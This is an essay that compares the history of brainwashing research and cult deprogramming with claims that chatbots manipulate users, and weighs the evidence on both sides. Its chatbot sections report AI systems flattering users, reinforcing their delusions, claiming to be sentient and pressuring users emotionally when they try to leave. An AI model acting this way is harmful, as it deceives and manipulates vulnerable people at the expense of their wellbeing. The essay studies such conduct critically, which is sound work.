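# Lessons from the brainwashing debate for claims that AI systems manipulate users

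## What brainwashing theory claimed and what is claimed of chatbots

Brainwashing is the popular name for the idea that a deliberate programme of influence can replace a person's beliefs against their will. The word came into English around the start of the Korean War to describe what Chinese Communists were doing to their own citizens and, soon afterwards, to American prisoners. From the 1970s to the 1990s, American courts and scholars argued over a wider version of the idea, that new religious movements (the scholars' neutral term for groups that critics called cults) could override their members' will without force. Researchers, journalists and people suing AI companies now make similar claims about chatbots, and a few of them use the word "brainwashing".

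### Hunter's word and the prison studies

Edward Hunter, an American journalist who had worked in wartime intelligence and later with the CIA, introduced the word "brainwashing" to the public in a Miami newspaper in September 1950 and in a book, *Brainwashing in Red China*, the following year. He translated it from a Chinese colloquialism, *xi nao*, literally "wash brain". Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of Brainwashing and How It Shaped America* quotes his claim that the process would turn its victim into "a living puppet—a human robot" without any outward sign. Hunter was much less clear about how it worked. *The history of brainwashing*, by the historian Pick, quotes him likening it to witchcraft, "with its incantations, trances, poisons and potions".

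Within three years, the behavior of American prisoners of war seemed to support his claims. Colonel Frank Schwable and other captives falsely confessed to waging germ warfare in Korea. By Smithsonian magazine's count, 5,000 of 7,200 prisoners either signed confessions or petitioned their government to end the war, and 21 Americans refused to come home. But prisoners could sign a confession without believing it, and much of the research that followed tried to distinguish compliance from belief.

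Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist, and Edgar Schein, a psychologist, both examined prisoners of war on their release in 1953. Each then studied civilians whom the Chinese had put through a more thorough version of the treatment, an official programme of ideological re-education called "thought reform". For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton (1961) conducted long interviews in Hong Kong with 25 Westerners just released from Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese intellectuals, most of whom had gone through reform at universities or "revolutionary colleges". He thought the process was real and powerful, but he rejected the popular picture of a magic technique that nobody could resist. He reduced thought reform to two elements, confession of past evil and re-education in the Communist image.

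Schein (1960), in *Brainwashing*, described the prison process step by step. When the prisoner was arrested, his captors told him that he was guilty and that his first task was to work out what he was guilty of. Poor food, lost sleep and sometimes manacles wore down his body. His cellmates, Chinese prisoners further along in their own reform, criticised him day and night and treated him only as a criminal. Schein called this stage "unfreezing". "Changing" began when the prisoner, looking for a way out, came to identify with a cellmate and to look at his own past from what the Communists called the people's standpoint. An innocent letter about a trip through farmland now looked to him like economic intelligence for the American enemy. Once he confessed in those terms, the people around him gave him friendship and support again. Whether the new outlook lasted depended a good deal on whether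 anyone supported it after he got home.

Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) dropped the word "brainwashing" in favor of "coercive persuasion", which they used as the title of their book, *Coercive Persuasion*. They wrote that the prisoners "were coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded". People in the cells really argued with one another and mostly believed what they were saying. The researchers found no evidence for the popular theory that the Chinese had borrowed their methods from Pavlov's conditioning experiments.

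The method produced few converts among Westerners. Lifton counted one among his 25 Western subjects and had heard of one or two more among scores of other cases. Three or four years after release, most of his subjects judged Communism more harshly than they had before their arrest. Schein estimated that perhaps 50 Westerners at most had undergone the full treatment, and he called successful brainwashing "a rare outcome". He found virtually no ideological conversion among the prisoners of war, despite their collaboration. Among the civilians he and his colleagues studied, some conceded nothing, and others signed confessions they did not believe. A very small group came home praising their captors, then concluded within a few weeks to a year that they had complied against their will. A few kept the new outlook, mainly as a concern for the underprivileged and a distaste for money and ambition,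 but as far as the researchers could tell, none of them joined a political group.

Neither study can give a success rate. Schein's team interviewed only 15 people, chosen because they had experienced the method at its most intense. Lifton's Chinese subjects had all left the mainland, and he called them thought reform failures. This is selection bias, in which the people studied differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. Here it hides successes, since a Chinese convert had no reason to go to Hong Kong. The studies are therefore good evidence that lasting change was rare among Westerners who went home to a society that disagreed with their captors, but much weaker evidence about people who stayed. Lifton did think that imprisonment had affected his Western subjects. Years later they were still struggling with the fear and guilt it had caused, though many also felt that the ordeal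 had strengthened them.

### From prisons to religious groups

One sentence in *Coercive Persuasion* did much to extend the idea beyond prisons. Schein and colleagues held that their model fitted any case in which "physical, social or psychological forces" kept a person from leaving the source of influence. They had convents, mental hospitals and reformatories in mind as well as Chinese cells, and they meant the comparison to be morally neutral. But because the model included social and psychological forces, it could also apply to people who were not physically confined.

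The psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe took the idea furthest. *Attacks on Peripheral versus Central Elements of Self* (Ofshe and Singer, 1986) described a "second generation" of programmes in religious, therapeutic and self-improvement groups. Such a group cannot force people to attend, so it begins with something the recruit already wants, such as a cure, a career or company. Members then shower the newcomer with affection. The recruit may gradually move into the group's housing, take a job in its business and let outside friendships lapse, until expulsion would mean losing nearly everything at once. Ofshe and Singer also thought the newer methods attacked more central parts of the self than the Chinese ones, which had targeted a person's politics and social position. The newer groups targeted family relations, sexual experience and painful memories, using hypnosis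 and other techniques taken from clinical practice.

Ofshe and Singer answered the obvious objection, that China could imprison people and a church cannot, by arguing that physical force had never been the main means of influence. The revolutionary colleges used no physical abuse and most students entered them voluntarily, yet on the limited evidence available the colleges produced more breakdowns than the prisons did. On this reading, the pressure came from a group of peers who knew a person's history and could shame or comfort them at will. The argument seems fair about distress but weaker about belief, because a breakdown is not a conversion and the colleges were not free of force either. Ofshe and Singer themselves noted that people outside the prisons often took part knowing they could be imprisoned for resisting. They also conceded that a member's apparent faith in the group often fades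 quickly after departure, much as it had among the released prisoners.

Richard Delgado, a law professor, turned the extended idea into a legal argument in articles from 1977 onwards. He argued that valid consent needs both knowledge and capacity, and that deceptive recruitment prevents recruits from having both at once. In his account, recruits can still judge freely at the first meeting but do not know what the group is, and by the time they find out, they have lost the capacity to judge.

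*Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986), written by a task force that Singer chaired for the American Psychological Association, made the related claim that people can make uninformed and damaging decisions under the illusion that they are choosing freely. If that is right, a member's statement that she joined of her own accord is not evidence against the theory, and it is hard to see what she could say that would be. The task force conceded that nobody had reliable data for comparing rates of harm in such groups with those in the rest of society.

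The thesis that reached the courts bundled together three claims:

- Some groups use a coordinated technique of influence that an observer can describe.
- People who undergo it lose the capacity to choose, even without force or threats.
- An expert can examine a person and detect that loss.

The prison studies are good evidence that a technique existed, at least inside prisons. They fit poorly with the claim that prisoners lost the capacity to choose, since many complied while privately disagreeing, as people do when they can still choose but all the options are bad. Lifton's criteria for thought reform describe environments, so a doctor can't use them to determine whether a particular person in such an environment has stopped choosing or has merely chosen something strange.

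The claim to detect lost capacity was nonetheless strong. In *United States v. Fishman*, a fraud case whose defendant blamed the Church of Scientology for his state of mind, the federal judge, Jensen (1990), wrote that Singer and Ofshe claimed they could "pinpoint with scientific accuracy" how much non-physical pressure would overcome a given personality. He excluded their testimony on the subject. His opinion also credits Lifton and Schein with finding coercive persuasion "remarkably effective", which is hard to reconcile with one convert in 25.

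### Four claims about chatbots

Discussions of AI manipulation combine separate claims in much the same way. People make at least four such claims, and any of them could be true while the others were false.

The most general claim is that AI systems persuade unusually well. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, a model now several generations old. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive side in 64 per cent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. The study tested short arguments on set topics and did not suggest that anyone's will was overpowered.

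A narrower and more alarming claim is that chatbots reinforce delusions. Psychiatrists and journalists have described people whose fixed false beliefs appeared or worsened during heavy use. These can be called "chatbot-associated delusions", as long as the term is not taken to mean that the chatbot caused them. In August 2025 The New York Times reported the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent some 300 hours over three weeks with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory. He asked the program more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. The suspected cause is usually sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

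Another claim is that chatbots make users dependent on them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who talked to a chatbot daily for four weeks. Those who used it more reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants largely chose how long to spend, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

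The last claim is that a chatbot will steer users to serve its company's interests, because the company can profit when people keep talking. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 1,200 farewells that users had typed to six popular companion apps. In more than a third of cases, the app replied with emotional pressure, such as a guilt-laden remark or a hint that the user was about to miss something. This comes closest to the recruiting tactics that Ofshe and Singer described, although pressure during a goodbye is far less serious than losing a job and home.

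None of these four examples shows a person losing the capacity to choose. That further claim is usually made by analogy. In the Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?* (2025), the historian of science Rebecca Lemov argues that social media and companion chatbots resemble brainwashing because a stream of shocks disorients people, a narrow range of sources then surrounds them, and the messages are aimed at each person's emotions. She calls the result "hyper-persuasion". The shocks and narrow sources fit a social media feed better than a conversation with a chatbot, but the emotional targeting is more plausible there. Lemov knows the history well and her comparison is suggestive, but it offers no evidence on how often any of this happens, or to whom.

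### How the cases differ

The table sets the three situations side by side. Its middle column follows Ofshe and Singer's description, which many scholars of religion disputed.

| | Chinese prison | Religious or therapy group | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Impossible | Possible, but may cost home, work and friends | The user closes the program |
| Other people | Cellmates who all press the same view | Members who all press the same view | Usually none |
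| Availability | Constant, whether or not the prisoner wants it | As much of the day as the group controls | Any hour, at the user's wish |
| Fit to the person | Cellmates study a compulsory life story | Members learn intimate history in group exercises | Replies follow what the user writes, sometimes across many conversations |
| Record | Written confessions, otherwise memory | Mostly memory | Full text of both sides |

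The absence of a group is the most important difference for anyone applying the old theory to chatbots. Schein thought the unanimity of a prisoner's cellmates was nearly impossible to resist, because one or two people may be wrong, but a person has to take a view seriously when three or more seem to hold it independently. A chatbot is only one voice, and its users can easily consult others. Brooks began to doubt his theory after he put it to a rival company's chatbot, an outside check that prisoners in Peking did not have. Schein's wording does allow loneliness or attachment to count as a psychological force that keeps users from leaving. But it would also cover most friendships, which suggests that it is too loose to settle whether the theory applies to chatbots.

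Chatbots look more like the older cases in how they adapt to the individual, and they may go further. Ofshe and Singer put great weight on peers who knew a person's history and could use it. A chatbot can also draw on a long private history, and it doesn't get tired or bored.

The parties' aims also differ. The cellmates meant to change the prisoner, but a chatbot may have no intentions at all, and its maker may never have wanted the effect. Feedback training, which adjusts a model towards responses that people rate highly or are predicted to like, can unintentionally produce a model that flatters users.

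Anyone investigating the newer claims has one clear advantage, the transcript. Lifton valued his Hong Kong interviews because he reached people within days of their release. When he visited many of them again three and four years later, he found that they had begun to reconstruct what had happened. Most of the evidence about religious groups came from memories older than that. An investigator who can get a chatbot's log can read what the chatbot said and when, but can't tell from it what the user would have come to believe without the chatbot.

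### The earlier dispute in dates

- 1950–51: Hunter popularises the word "brainwashing" in an article and a book.
- 1953: Prisoners of war return from Korea; 21 Americans refuse to come home.
- 1961: Lifton and Schein publish their books on thought reform and coercive persuasion.
- 1976: At the trial of Patricia Hearst, an heiress who joined in a bank robbery with the radicals who had kidnapped her, four experts liken her treatment to that of the Korean War prisoners, as Lemov recounts in the Harvard Gazette.
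- 1977: Delgado publishes his first major article on consent and religious groups.
- 1978: More than 900 followers of Jim Jones die at Jonestown in Guyana, and public alarm about cults grows.
- 1986: Ofshe and Singer publish their "second generation" paper, and Singer's task force finishes its draft report.
- 1987: A board of the American Psychological Association rejects the task force's report.
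- 1990: Jensen excludes Singer's and Ofshe's testimony on thought reform in *United States v. Fishman*.

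## Accounts from former members and from chatbot users

Former members supplied most of the evidence for the theory that religious groups could override a person's will without force. Margaret Singer, the psychologist who testified for the theory, said in 1978 that she had interviewed nearly 300 of them (interview reprinted in Karbe 1981, *Rehabilitation ... American Experiences*). In 1983 she told a California court that she had interviewed 260 former members of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church alone.

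Most of what is known about chatbot-associated delusions comes from people who think a chatbot harmed them, and from their doctors, relatives and lawyers. Scholars argued for years over how far to believe similar accounts from former members, and nearly all of their arguments also apply to the chatbot cases.

### Singer's interviews

No other researcher could check what Singer's subjects had told her. In a 1987 brief to the California Supreme Court, the American Psychological Association and 23 scholars pointed out that, by her own testimony, she had no written record of most of the interviews. She also had not published a statistical breakdown of them.

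The brief was advocacy. Its signatories wanted to keep Singer's testimony out of a lawsuit against the church, and several of them had written studies it relied on. Six weeks later, the association asked to withdraw its name for what it called procedural reasons. But the most damaging fact came from Singer herself, who had written in 1979 that at least 75 per cent of the people she had interviewed had not left their groups voluntarily. Most had seen deprogrammers, who tried to make members give up a group's beliefs, often after seizing and confining them.

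So her sample left out contented members and everyone who went to a recruiting workshop but never joined, and it contained few of the people who had simply left. The brief compared her method to judging marriage by interviewing divorced people.

Interviews like these are still good evidence of some events and experiences. If dozens of people who have never met give similar accounts of the recruiting weekend, it probably went roughly as they say. The interviews also show that some people left the church in serious distress, but they can't show how common that distress was or that the church caused it. A former member who says that her will was overpowered is offering an explanation of her past, which she may have picked up after she left.

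### How people left and what they said afterwards

In the early 1980s, several researchers found that former members who had walked out of these groups were much less likely to say they had been brainwashed than those whose families had them abducted. If the brainwashing account were simply an accurate description of life in the groups, both should have given it about equally often.

Trudy Solomon surveyed 100 former Unification Church members for a study published in 1981. She concluded that contact with the anti-cult movement, a loose network of parents, deprogrammers and support organisations, shaped how people saw their time in the church. Lewis (1986), in *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience*, surveyed 154 former members of various controversial groups, 42 of them from the Unification Church, and likewise found that the more contact people had had with the movement, the more hostile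 and stereotyped their view of their old group was. Galanter (1983), in *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, studied 66 people who had left the church, most of whom kept some loyalty to it and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed thought worse of the church and had gone on to coerce other members into leaving.

In *Post-involvement attitudes of voluntary defectors from controversial new religious movements*, Wright (1984) interviewed 45 people who had all left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas or the Children of God by their own choice. He recruited them mainly through posters and newspaper advertisements around universities in the American Northeast. He asked each to pick a description of how they now felt: indifferent, angry, duped or brainwashed, or wiser for the experience. Two thirds chose "wiser", and four people (9 per cent) chose "duped or brainwashed".

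Wright concluded that 91 per cent regarded their participation as entirely voluntary. That figure appears to include everyone who did not choose "duped or brainwashed", but some of those people may not have seen their participation as entirely voluntary. A person can feel wiser because she thinks the group manipulated her. Wright noticed that for a few people "wiser" was a way to salvage something from what they saw as a mistake. Still, most deprogrammed people said that the group had coerced them psychologically, and that difference is too big for the wording of one question to explain.

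According to the 1987 brief, Singer may have been recording the effects of deprogramming and attributing them to the church, because deprogrammers taught people the brainwashing account. Singer testified in a British case that deprogrammers explained to members how mind control had changed them, and Lewis considered this explanation one of the most essential parts of deprogramming.

Linda Epstein's case shows how unreliable such a statement could be. In March 1975, the 19-year-old Hare Krishna devotee spent three nights with deprogrammers in a Toronto hotel room and then signed a statement they had prepared. In it she declared that the movement's leaders had controlled her mind so completely that she would have killed her parents on their orders. She also asked the authorities to remove her if she ever went back, whatever she might say at the time. By the end of the year she had gone back.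 She then swore an affidavit that she had rejoined voluntarily, and said that she had signed the earlier statement under duress. Each document matched the views of the people around her when she signed it, so it would be hard to learn from either what the Hare Krishnas had done.

People could hear of brainwashing without meeting a deprogrammer. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* cites a survey of 1,000 New York residents in which 43 per cent agreed that it takes brainwashing to move someone from an organised religion to a cult. Wright's subjects had presumably heard the idea too, but hardly any of them used it. This seems to me to favor the view that deprogrammers did more than supply a vocabulary.

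But the two kinds of former member differed before anyone taught them anything. Families had no reason to abduct a member who was about to leave anyway, so deprogrammers mostly saw firmly committed members. People who left on their own had also just learned that they could. The link that Solomon and Lewis found could also run in the other direction, because people who already hated their old group had more reason to seek out its enemies. Teaching probably explains a good part of the difference, but none of these studies can show how much.

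### Distress after leaving

Former members' distress is harder to explain as something they learned to say. In *The cult withdrawal syndrome*, Lewis and Bromley (1987) asked 154 former members, apparently the same people as in Lewis's survey, about seven symptoms that an earlier study had blamed on cults. They included nightmares, memory loss, violent outbursts, hallucinations or delusions, and "floating", a sudden slip back into the group's state of mind.

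| How they left | People | Reported at least one symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Walked away without counselling | 89 | 27% |
| Had voluntary "exit counselling" | 29 | 76% |
| Deprogrammed against their will | 36 | 89% |

Lewis and Bromley took this as evidence that the manner of leaving did more harm than the group did. Length of membership, which should have mattered if the group was to blame, generally made no difference. However, most of the increase is between people who had no counselling and people who chose it (the middle row), and nobody had abducted either group. The counsellors may have taught people to see themselves as damaged, but it is at least as likely that people who already felt damaged sought counselling.

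A rival survey, published by Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and colleagues in 1986, had contrary results. It covered 353 former members, nearly three quarters of them deprogrammed, and found that the deprogrammed ones had less depression, loneliness and insomnia than the rest and recovered sooner. It also found that people who had spent more time on their group's rituals had more symptoms, but the link was weak. The highest reported correlation was 0.21, for emotional symptoms such as depression, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

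Neither survey assigned people to a way of leaving, so neither can separate the effects of deprogramming from differences in the kind of people who went through it. The only finding they share is that many people felt bad afterwards.

### The quarrel over former members' testimony

Some sociologists went much further than doubting former members' accounts of brainwashing. In 1979 David Bromley, Anson Shupe and J. D. Ventimiglia wrote that, for their purposes, it did not matter whether former members' "atrocity stories" were true. They were interested in how the stories served to justify action against the groups. Bryan Wilson, a leading British scholar of sects, argued that neither researchers nor courts could readily treat "apostates", his word for former members who turn against the group, as reliable sources. Wilson made this argument in a booklet that the Church of Scientology published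 in 1994, though that does not make him wrong.

Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers University who had lived with many religious communes, thought that his colleagues had become apologists for the movements they studied. *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* (Allen, 1998) describes the dispute that followed his articles of 1997 and 1998. Zablocki charged that sociologists discounted the accounts of people who left in anger, and that the movements had given significant sums to scholars who studied them. Allen names five prominent scholars who had attended conferences that the movements subsidised, among them Bromley, the co-author of the study of distress. Those who answered her said, more or less, that a free conference could not buy them. Zablocki also disagreed with Singer and Ofshe, who placed brainwashing at the start of membership. He thought that, where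 it happened, it came after months or years.

His best point was that if researchers must disregard people who left, they have to rely on people who stayed, who have their own reasons to slant their accounts. Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979), in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, tested 50 current and former members and found no sign of mental illness in the legal sense. But the current members scored higher than the former ones on a scale designed to detect people who present themselves too favorably. Many current members feared deprogramming, and the researchers had offered to give the results to a court if needed.

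The groups also controlled access to their current members. Langone notes in *Research on destructive cults* that Galanter got full cooperation from Unification Church members at a meeting the church had organised. Another team posted 100 questionnaires to current members of such groups and received no replies. The 1987 brief concedes in a footnote that interviewing only loyal members would be as unreliable as Singer's method.

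In a 1996 study, Zablocki also tested the reliability of former members' answers by comparing 105 people who had left religious communities with 176 who still believed and 109 members of non-religious communes. The former members' answers were no less consistent than those of the other groups. This is evidence against the charge that they improvised their accounts, but it doesn't show that the accounts were accurate, because someone can give the same mistaken account every time.

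Checking a former member's account means comparing its particular claims with outside evidence. Lord Justice Ward did this in a 1995 English custody case about a child whose mother belonged to The Family, the later name of the Children of God. He was wary of the former members who testified. He thought one was deliberately crude and another so emotional that he looked for corroboration. But anti-cult groups had obtained a large body of the movement's own publications, and the other side barely disputed their authenticity. He wrote of one witness, who described years of sexual abuse as a child, that "even stripping away layers of blackness, the picture still remains black".

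Ward could check what had happened. Singer and colleagues similarly argued in their task force report that many so-called atrocity tales were factual. Their examples included a finding by federal health officials that women in one Indiana sect died in childbirth at about 100 times the state's average rate. Facts like that can show that a group is dangerous, and can justify a court in acting, but they don't show whether its members had lost the ability to choose. Former members are often good witnesses to events, but neither they nor the members who stay have special access to what caused their beliefs.

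### Four rival explanations

Suppose that former members really were unwell, and that their symptoms were genuine. One unpublished study at Ohio University supports this. The researchers asked 58 students to fill in psychological tests as if they were former cult members in treatment, and on most measures the students reported worse symptoms than 45 real ones did. People who were faking would probably have overdone it too. There remain four ways in which the group might not be the cause, and the 1987 brief lists them:

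- The person was already unwell before joining.
- Some third factor, such as a bad family life, produced both the illness and the joining.
- The deprogramming did the damage.
- The person was having trouble readjusting to ordinary life.

The brief quotes Singer's own 1966 article on allergies against her, because she had used the same reasoning there. She objected that researchers who found emotional problems in allergic patients could not tell whether the problems or the allergies came first, or whether something else had caused both. She added that some of the patients were already in psychiatric treatment, which would have skewed the comparison.

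There is some evidence of distress before joining. Galanter and colleagues (1979), in *The "Moonies"*, questioned 237 members of the Unification Church, who remembered much more distress before conversion than after it. But converts have good reason to remember their old lives as miserable. Across seven samples, between 7 and 62 per cent of members had had counselling before joining. The average was about a third, the same as in one comparison group of young people who had never joined. The results of a Swedish survey of 43 former members of a group called Word of Life are harder to explain by earlier distress. Only 2 per cent had received care in a psychiatric clinic or hospital before they joined, compared with 26 per cent after they left.

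That survey leaves most other explanations open. A crisis can lead someone to join a religious group and also put them in hospital a few years later. In one study of 106 members, about a third said they had joined during a personal or family crisis. Leaving is also hard in itself. In Galanter's 1983 sample, 36 per cent had had serious emotional problems after leaving, but they seemed stable an average of nearly four years later. Wright found that 40 per cent of voluntary leavers had some difficulty in the first year, and that 89 per cent had settled back into society within two years. This pattern fits readjustment, but it also fits slow recovery from something the group did. Researchers could have compared former members with people leaving convents, communes or the Marines, but they mostly did not.

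### Clinical reports on chatbot-associated delusions

Doctors have begun to publish cases in which a chatbot seems to have played a part in psychosis, and the same explanations need ruling out. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. The doctors read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and told her she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication.

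She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Either can bring on psychosis without chatbot use. Three months later she became psychotic again. The relapse would have been stronger evidence that the chatbot played a role if she had returned to it while everything else stayed the same. But she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and continued to use chatbots heavily, so the relapse doesn't show which of these was responsible. Pierre and colleagues rightly present the case only as evidence that delusions can emerge for the first time in someone absorbed in a chatbot.

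The most serious worry in these cases is that a third factor caused both the heavy chatbot use and the delusions, and this is a greater worry than it was with religious groups. Mania, for example, makes people sleep less, talk more and form grand ideas. Someone in its early stages may well spend ten hours a night typing to a chatbot, and the delusions will then appear after the heavy use whether or not the chatbot contributed to them. The San Francisco psychiatrist Keith Sakata said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people that year who were hospitalized after losing touch with reality in connection with AI. He added that AI was rarely the only factor, and mentioned job loss, drugs and existing mood disorders.

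Larger collections of cases raise the same problem of who gets into the sample. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 people whose use appeared to have done harm, most often by reinforcing delusions. This is better than relying on patients to come forward with a grievance. But the search could find a healthy person whom a chatbot had made ill only if that person then came into psychiatric care. It would also have missed any patient whose doctor never asked about chatbots or never wrote down the answer.

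In *Delusions by Design?*, Morrin and colleagues (2025) drew on 17 cases, most of them from press reports, and identified recurring themes such as a spiritual awakening, a conviction that the chatbot is conscious or divine, and a romantic attachment to it. These themes may help doctors decide what to ask about, but they may also reflect what reporters find interesting.

### Support groups, journalists and lawyers

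Collections of accounts of harm from chatbots resemble the deprogrammers' samples in that they draw on people who already blame a chatbot, or whose relatives do. The people who gather these accounts are otherwise nothing like deprogrammers, and nobody has shown that they coach anyone. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that it had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group that the Canadian Étienne Brisson started after a relative's breakdown, collects stories from people who come to it for help. Also in November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of users and bereaved families.

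Some of the same people also appear in more than one source. Allan Brooks, the recruiter who believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, appears in a newspaper investigation, works with the support group and is a plaintiff in one of the seven suits. A reader who sees his story in all three places might count it as three cases.

To some degree, users are surely learning the account from one another, as Epstein learned hers. By late 2025, anyone coming out of a bad few weeks with a chatbot could read about "AI psychosis" in a newspaper and recognise their own experience. That may be a relief, and it may also be correct. But the number of people who describe themselves this way will rise with the publicity, even if the number of breakdowns stays level.

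Interventions and readjustment can do harm here too. Relatives may take away a phone or call the police, and doctors may hold someone in hospital against his will. Even without these interventions, a user who gives up a delusion has to face the colleagues he wrote to and the loss of the money he spent, and may have lost what felt like a close friend. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, many users with no delusions described something like grief, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. A low mood after quitting a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot had been harming the user.

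### What a chat log adds and leaves out

Chat logs record conversations as they happen, before anyone has taught the users to see themselves as victims. If a user later says that the chatbot told him he was a genius, an investigator can check the log.

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them, many of whom came from a support group. They classed 15.5 per cent of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking, and found that the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. On this evidence, the users' complaints about what the chatbots told them were largely true.

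A log also records the order in which things were said. Brooks's conversation began with an ordinary question about the number pi, and readers can follow it from there to the point where the chatbot was telling him that he had made a historic discovery. That counts against the idea that he arrived with the delusion fully formed. The log is less useful for judging whether an illness was already developing before the conversation, because it shows when someone first expressed a belief, and they may have held it earlier.

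A chat log is also not enough to settle a diagnosis. The New York Times showed Brooks's conversation to the psychiatrist Nina Vasan, who read hundreds of pages and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use might have mattered. Brooks disagreed, and his own therapist, who had met him, did not think he was psychotic. A diagnosis depends partly on facts about his life outside the chat, such as how much he was sleeping, what he was smoking and whether he had ever been like this before.

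Sometimes there is no chat log against which to check a user's account. Doctors in Washington State described a 60-year-old man who became paranoid and began hallucinating after replacing the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He said he got the idea after consulting ChatGPT. Bromide poisoning explained the psychosis, so if the chatbot contributed, it did so by giving bad chemistry advice. The doctors never obtained his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT a similar question, bromide was among the answers. This makes his account plausible but doesn't confirm it.

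When lawyers have the log, they choose what to quote. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI and quoted disturbing passages from his conversations with ChatGPT. The company replied that the full record showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both sides can be quoting accurately. A message could have done harm despite the repeated directions to seek help, and the chatbot could have made a difference to someone already at risk.

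Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient appeared much more often in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for a very long time may tend to draw them out. To find out, researchers would need equally long conversations from users who came to no harm. Those conversations are the most important omission from all of these logs, since unharmed users have no reason to join a support group or call a lawyer.

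## Deprogramming and other interventions against the person's will

Many former members who said that a group had controlled their minds first heard that explanation from people holding them captive. Deprogramming began with Ted Patrick, a California state employee with no training in psychology, who started taking young people out of religious groups in the early 1970s. By 1980 he claimed that families had hired him more than 2,000 times, and other deprogrammers, many trained by him, were doing the same work.

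### What deprogrammers did

Parents usually paid for a deprogramming and often took part in it. Relatives or hired guards pulled the member into a van, or the family invited her home and then refused to let her leave. They held her in a house, motel room or cabin, and someone stayed with her at all times. For days or sometimes weeks, deprogrammers and former members argued with her about the group. They denounced its leader, pointed out where he had broken his own teachings, and sometimes burned his picture to shock her. In many accounts, they told her she could go only when she gave up her beliefs.

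Sylvia Buford, an associate of Patrick's, described the stages of a successful deprogramming. Captives first lose respect for the leader, then notice contradictions between the group's ideals and its conduct. At a breaking point, they begin to accept the deprogrammers' view. They then voice their own complaints and finally identify with the deprogrammers. Schein had described something very similar in Chinese prisons, where prisoners began to change once they identified with a cellmate.

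The judge's account in *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, shows how rough deprogramming could be. In August 1982 William Eilers, who was 24 and on crutches, was leaving a clinic with his pregnant wife, Sandy, when guards and relatives seized them. The couple belonged to an authoritarian group called the Disciples of the Lord Jesus Christ. Four men carried Eilers to a room with boarded-up windows, and his captors kept him handcuffed to a bed for at least two days. He eventually pretended to cooperate, and after five and a half days he jumped from a car and shouted for help.

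Nobody kept reliable statistics on how often deprogramming worked. In a survey of parents that Langone published in 1984, about a third of the attempts failed. The other two thirds can't all be credited to deprogramming, because many members of these groups soon left on their own. The evidence on whether deprogramming injured people is no better, because surveys such as Lewis and Bromley's could not separate its effects from differences in who went through it. Carol Giambalvo, who worked with an anti-cult organisation in the 1980s, recalled accounts of beatings, weapons and rape. She thought such cases were a minority and that deprogramming had helped free many people.

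Some of those people were grateful. Sandy Eilers stayed with the deprogrammers, had not returned to the group by the time of the ruling, and divorced her husband, who was still a member. David Molko and Tracy Leal, whom deprogrammers had abducted from the Unification Church, later sued the church over its recruiting, in a case that reached the Supreme Court of California. It would be wrong to dismiss this gratitude as a product of pressure, since people who could have gone back stayed away for years. But although it shows that they preferred their new lives, it doesn't show that they had been unable to choose their old ones, or that nobody could have persuaded them to leave without confining them.

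### Court orders and tolerant judges

Some parents first asked a court for a temporary conservatorship, an order that gives one adult control over another. Legislators had meant these orders mainly for people too old or ill to manage their affairs. But California's statute also covered anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons", and the parents' lawyers argued that this described a member of the Unification Church.

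In March 1977 a San Francisco judge granted such orders to the parents of five adult members. The parents' psychiatrist had seen each member for a little over an hour. He reported poor memories, limited vocabularies and a childlike smile that persisted even when he was hostile. He conceded that one of them, Barbara Underwood, had no symptoms of any standard psychiatric diagnosis. A psychologist added that the members' drawings looked like those of prisoners of war who had undergone coercive persuasion. The members' own psychologist gave them three tests that he said would reveal such symptoms, and found none. The judge did not say which experts he believed. He said that he could see a parent's love for his child, and "I don't even have to go beyond that."

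In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), the California Court of Appeal set the orders aside. The judges thought the phrase about artful and designing persons might make sense when someone was losing property, but was too vague for "the world of ideas", where advertisers and salesmen try to persuade everybody. They held that the state could not treat an adult against his will unless he was "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for his own food, clothing or shelter. They wrote that accepting less would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

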